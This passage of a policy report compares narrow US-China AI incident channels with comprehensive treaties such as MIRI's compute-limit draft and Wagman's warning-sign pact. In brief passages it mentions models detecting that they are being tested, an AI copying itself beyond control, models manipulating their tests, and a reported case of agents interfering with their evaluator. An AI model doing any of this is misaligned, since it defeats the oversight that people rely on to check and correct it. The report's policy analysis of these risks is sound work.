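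The report compares three crises. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies, and governments strengthened institutions that already existed. In 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to such attacks, but few new international rules followed because no organisation was ready to write them. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued over the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines.

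From these cases, Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if:

- the problem is clear and undeniable;
- it harms all the major powers to a similar degree;
- it occurs in a field where people trust the experts;
- organisations that can coordinate a response already exist.

Three cases chosen for their variety cannot establish how often crises lead to good rules. But the list helps to separate the more promising crises from the less promising. If faulty AI systems froze payments in New York, Shanghai and London on the same day, all the major powers would want a solution, and central banks already work together. If an American company's AI agent shut down Chinese hospitals, the two governments would be more likely to argue about blame. An incident channel might help in the second case by establishing some shared facts before accusations began.

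Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft "off-the-shelf" agreements now. Each draft would set out the main duties, and negotiators could add or remove sections to suit a particular crisis. They cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which extended the Montreal Protocol to another group of chemicals. A full draft existed years before governments were ready to accept it.

The test ban supports this advice, but it also suggests that having a draft ready may not be enough. In August 1962, two months before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and Britain proposed drafts of a full ban and a limited one. The crisis made both superpowers keener to agree, but they still disagreed on how many inspectors could enter the Soviet Union, so they chose the limited ban, which required none. A prepared text for a comprehensive AI treaty could also be set aside for a narrower one unless governments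 have already tested ways to verify it and know which inspections they would accept.

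## What dangers would narrow agreements leave, and what is the case for a comprehensive treaty?

An incident channel carries warnings after something has gone wrong, so it offers little protection against an irreversible AI disaster. It also leaves companies free to race to build more powerful models. For these reasons, some researchers and lawyers want a comprehensive treaty, or at least an agreed way to slow development. Supporters of narrow agreements usually reply that the major powers would not sign such a treaty, while governments can set up a channel now.

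### Disasters that nobody can reverse

A warning is most useful when someone can still limit the damage. If an AI agent disrupts hospitals, its developer can switch it off and the hospitals can restore their records. But if a much more capable system copied itself to thousands of computers in many countries before anyone noticed, other governments could learn of the problem from a prompt and honest notice, but none of them could solve it.

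Campaigners for binding limits make this their central argument. In September 2025 more than 200 former leaders, diplomats, Nobel laureates and AI experts asked governments to agree on "do-not-cross" limits for AI by the end of 2026, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety as saying that "the goal is not to react after a major incident occurs".

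An incident channel also does not slow the race between developers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him. A company that thinks this way gains nothing by slowing down alone, and having to report accidents does not change that.

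Supporters of narrow agreements can answer that minimum standards apply before an accident happens. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* calls testing before release the strongest point of agreement between the two countries. The voluntary American scheme that President Trump ordered in June 2026 would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. But testers may miss a danger if the model detects that it is being tested.

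The objection matters less if smaller, survivable AI failures would come before an irreversible one, because governments could then learn from the early failures and tighten their standards in time.

The case for a comprehensive treaty also depends on how likely an irreversible disaster is. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 2 per cent chance over ten years that a misunderstood AI accident starts a war, and that a crisis channel would halve that chance. If the chance of an irreversible loss of control is 0.1 per cent, the channel reduces the combined danger from about 2.1 to 1.1 per cent. If that chance is 10 per cent, the combined danger falls only from about 12 to 11 per cent. The channel reduces the chance of war by the same amount in both cases, but in the second about nine-tenths of the combined danger remains.

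Researchers disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nobody has a record of successfully forecasting such an event, so the survey is better evidence of uncertainty than of the size of the risk.

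### False reassurance

A government might point to a crisis channel when voters ask what it is doing about AI, and people might take months without a notice as a sign that AI is safe. Public interest in a full nuclear test ban fell after the limited treaty of 1963, although the treaty was probably only one of the causes.

So far the US-China channel does not seem to have quietened demands for more. Singapore proposed a UN convention on AI safety the day after the White House announced the channel. In October, Salib (2026) argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would never accept a deal that left it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to throttle China's AI progress to obtain a deal that slowed both countries. But these demands came from officials and specialists, who would notice the channel's limits anyway, and two months is too short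 to judge its effect on the public.

Some supporters of talks see them as preparation for limits on AI development. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to use their September dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share AI research, as a step towards slowing development. The disagreement is political, because research on AI cannot show whether leaders will use talks as a starting point or as an excuse to do nothing else.

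### Deception and spying

Besides passing off an attack as an accident, a government could use the questions it receives through a crisis channel to learn what the other country has detected. Suppose an AI agent from Country A has entered nine hospitals in Country B, and Country B asks about six. Country A now knows that Country B has not found the other three. If the intrusions were accidental, Country A could warn Country B about those three, but if they were an attack, Country A's hackers would know which ones were still secret.

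Officials could reduce this risk by first asking an open question, such as which systems the agent reached. If the answer left out hospitals that Country B already knew about, Country B would have reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

Some American critics expect China to cheat on any AI agreement. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), writing for the American think tank National Institute for Public Policy, argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to break the rules. They think the rule of law would make Americans obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure its members did not. They compare this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles.

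The legal systems do differ, but that does not prove that China plans to cheat. The argument is also much stronger against a comprehensive treaty than against a crisis channel. A state that secretly broke a training limit might overtake a rival that obeyed it, whereas sending a false warning might gain it a few hours and would make the other side less likely to believe its next message. This dispute is mainly about China's intentions, although better verification would make them matter less.

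### Countries with no say

If an American company's AI agent disrupted hospitals in Kenya, nothing in the US-China agreement would require either government to warn Kenya. Most countries are not part of the channel, but an AI incident could affect any of them.

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, raised AI safety at the UN General Assembly in September 2026. According to Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, he thought it was too late to ask for a pause in development and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards. According to a commentary carried by Singapore Law Watch, countries that build no powerful models still need a voice because AI will reshape their economies, schools and hospitals. In the commentary's view, the UN is slow, but its Global Dialogue is valuable because it gives every country a seat.

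Supporters of a bilateral channel can reply that two governments will agree faster than 193, and that everyone benefits if the two avoid a war. The two governments could also promise to warn any third country that an incident might affect, as the 1986 nuclear accident convention requires, without making a narrow agreement much broader. A comprehensive treaty would not necessarily give other countries more influence, since the most developed draft leaves the main decisions to the United States and China.

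### The draft agreement to prevent superintelligence

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, published this draft in November 2025. Two of MIRI's leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. The draft would prevent the development of superintelligence until researchers knew how to make it safe, which might take decades. People could keep using existing AI systems.

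The main rule limits training compute.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Approval and monitoring |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit on training is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. It would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer training in the middle range would have to report its code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. Both the American and the Chinese inspectors on site would have to approve.

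Developers could still improve their models by finding better algorithms, so the draft also restricts research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. Inspectors would enforce these restrictions partly through interviews and whistleblowers. This may be harder than enforcing the limit on training, because a scientist can work out an idea on paper. A repressive government could also use the restrictions as a pretext to silence researchers.

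Intelligence agencies and police would look for chips already in use by studying sales records, electricity use and whistleblower reports. Owners could not keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips. Tamper-resistant devices might later replace some inspections.

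An H100 chip can perform about 990 trillion calculations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about 15 days to reach 10²² calculations and four years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴, so cheating with a small hidden cluster would be slow. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could pass the upper limit in less than three days, so inspectors would have to watch large sites almost constantly.

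The United States and China would both have to join the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure, and could impose sanctions on those that stayed out.

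The two countries would be the first members of an executive council, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that carried out the agreement. The veto might persuade both to join, but it would also let a government accused of cheating obstruct the response. Each country would keep the right to gather its own evidence.

MIRI's other version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives other states more power. Its council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and a majority could approve an inspection over American or Chinese objections. States would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities. In an emergency, the head of the new agency could change a training limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. This emergency power addresses the common complaint that a treaty cannot keep up with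 AI.

The coalition would respond to violations with export controls, sanctions and visa bans, and could disrupt a dangerous project if these failed. The annotated version calls the strongest responses "protective actions" and includes a procedure for settling disputes so that states seldom need them. Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That threat might deter a small country, but an attack on a data centre in the United States or China could start a nuclear war. The agreement would therefore depend heavily on both countries continuing to believe that superintelligence is too dangerous to build.

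### Why MIRI's researchers reject weaker measures

Scher and colleagues argue that safety standards cannot ensure that a very advanced AI system has goals reliably compatible with human welfare, because nobody, including scientists and regulators, knows how to do this. Developers have not yet stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards, which should be much easier. A government can require a company to run a test, but passing it proves little if nobody knows what test would be sufficient.

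They also consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. They expect delay to make a treaty harder to enforce. More factories may become able to make advanced chips, and AI systems may speed up AI research so much that governments have no time to react.

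In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Scher argues that states might obey a comprehensive treaty out of self-interest. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over its enemies, but a superintelligence that its owner could not control would kill the owner too. Leaders who believed this would have much less incentive to cheat, but a leader who trusted the country's engineers to control the system would still see an enormous advantage in building it first.

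Supporters of narrow agreements can point to drawbacks that Scher and colleagues admit. The draft would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and hurting industry and financial markets. They also acknowledge that governments lack the political will to adopt it, and nothing Trump or Xi said in 2026 suggests this has changed.

The two sides disagree about whether current methods will lead to AI that nobody can control, and how soon. Apart from that factual question, they disagree about the politics, namely whether fear of that outcome could bring the United States and China to accept inspections. Someone could agree with MIRI about the danger and still support an incident channel because they think no stronger agreement is available.

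A note in MIRI's annotated version advises against measures that let development continue while governments wait for clearer evidence, because that evidence may come too late. But MIRI's 2025 draft includes a plan to build up to the full agreement in stages. MIRI's objection is probably to small steps that do not commit anyone to the next one, as with the US-China texts of September.

### How a limit on AI would end

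A government asked to restrict its AI industry would want to know when the restriction would end. Finke (2026) examined this question in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, written for a research workshop in Seoul in July. In Finke's scenario, China and the members of NATO have agreed to limit training compute, some other countries have stayed out, and the main penalty for breaking the agreement is a damaged reputation.

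Finke distinguishes conditions for raising the limit from conditions for ending the agreement. None of the treaties Finke surveyed, which covered nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, included criteria for ending the whole treaty. They mainly set out what would happen if a state wanted to leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose.

Ideally, a condition would be met only when advanced AI had become safe enough to develop. It should also leave states some freedom, be easy to check and resemble conditions that have worked before. These aims conflict. It is easy to check whether five years have passed, but AI may be no safer by then. A council of experts could judge safety more directly, but governments might reject its verdict, and companies would work hard to satisfy the wording of any test it set.

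Finke recommends a limit for a fixed period. An organisation set up at the start would specify, at the end of the period, when development could safely continue. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre. If a country outside the agreement began to build one, a member could give notice and be free of the limit by the time it was finished.

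An easy exit would make governments more willing to join, but it could also help them prepare to leave. A state might build data centres while the limit applied, give notice and begin a huge training run four months later. Other members would have four months' warning, but they could respond in time only if they also had enough chips.

An incident channel avoids this problem, because governments would have no reason to close it once AI became safer. For a treaty that limits training, the main factual uncertainty is whether scientists could recognise safe development. There is also the political question of whether powerful governments would accept the scientists' judgment.

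### The lawyers' proposals

On 16 September 2026, shortly before the governments agreed on the channel, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from technology leaders required urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Hongju Koh was the US State Department's chief lawyer from 2009 to 2013. Companies seldom ask for government restrictions on their own products, so the warnings deserve attention, but a leading company might also benefit from rules that slowed its competitors.

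Legal efforts can begin without a new treaty. Talita Dias, writing in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, urged governments not to overlook existing international law. In the 1949 Corfu Channel case, for example, the International Court of Justice ruled that Albania should have warned British warships about mines in its waters. The treaty on naval mines applied only in wartime, so the court relied on general legal principles. A government that knew an AI agent was about to damage foreign hospitals might have a similar duty to warn. But a court would take years to decide and would need evidence of what the government knew. A narrow agreement with a clear notification threshold would be more useful during an incident.

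In November, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. The invented values below show how this could be true. Each number is the benefit to one country, and the other country faces the same choices.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
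|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 3 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

Each state does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) also think competition between countries over AI looks like a stag hunt.

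The result changes if a state that races alone can win a lasting lead worth 4 instead of 2. Racing is then better whatever the other state does, so more trust would not help. Which value is more realistic depends on how dangerous a race would be and how long a lead would last, which are largely questions about AI.

Whether each state will hold back is a political question, but verification can make the other more confident that it will. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. Research on verification supports part of this claim, but many of the methods still need work.

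Supporters of narrow agreements can accept the idea of a stag hunt without accepting a limit on AI. Babic and Wong say one benefit of cooperation is preventing dangerous mistakes, such as a spiral that begins when one country overestimates the threat from the other. An incident channel could help prevent some of these mistakes. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model for their parallel approach, because the two governments had to negotiate only when and how to announce a policy that both already favoured.

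### Wagman's pact without trust

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes something between an incident channel and a comprehensive treaty. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard, used to chair the risk group of FATF, the anti-money-laundering body. Wagman doubts that the two countries will soon agree on privacy, censorship or the military use of AI. But neither would benefit from AI that copies itself without permission, escapes oversight or helps cause a biological or cyber catastrophe.

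The governments would agree in advance on signs that developers were getting close to such abilities. Wagman's examples include:

- AI systems doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by themselves;
- more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests;
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities;
- unusual increases in the use of computing power;
- methods of development that make it harder for people to see what AI systems are doing.

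If these signs showed that dangerous abilities were developing faster than safeguards, developers would have to slow or pause certain work. Unlike an incident channel, the pact would therefore require action before a disaster. It would still allow development to continue until the warning signs appeared, which MIRI's draft would not.

Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants detection to be likely enough, and penalties large enough, that governments prefer to comply. A larger penalty can make up for weaker detection, so if the penalty doubles, the chance of detection needs to be only half as high. FATF has imposed such penalties on many smaller countries but has had much less success with powerful ones.

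Supporters of narrow agreements could object that any brake would still limit AI, and the US government opposes such limits. They could also ask who would decide that a warning sign had appeared. Shortly before Wagman wrote in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", citing the growing use of AI to develop AI and an incident in which OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. One government might conclude that the first two signs had already appeared, while the other called the first normal progress and the second an isolated fault.

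A model that manipulated its tests could hide its other dangerous abilities, so the signs might look reassuring when the danger was greatest. *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a 2025 proposal for a conditional treaty, relies less on such signs. It would require audits of all models above a compute threshold and allow a pause if the risk was too high, though auditors would still need reliable tests.

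Wagman's plan assumes that measurable signs will appear early enough and that both governments will stop when they see them. American and Chinese officials could begin to examine the first assumption in their existing dialogue by comparing which signs they already monitor and how they measure them. They could do this without promising to slow down.
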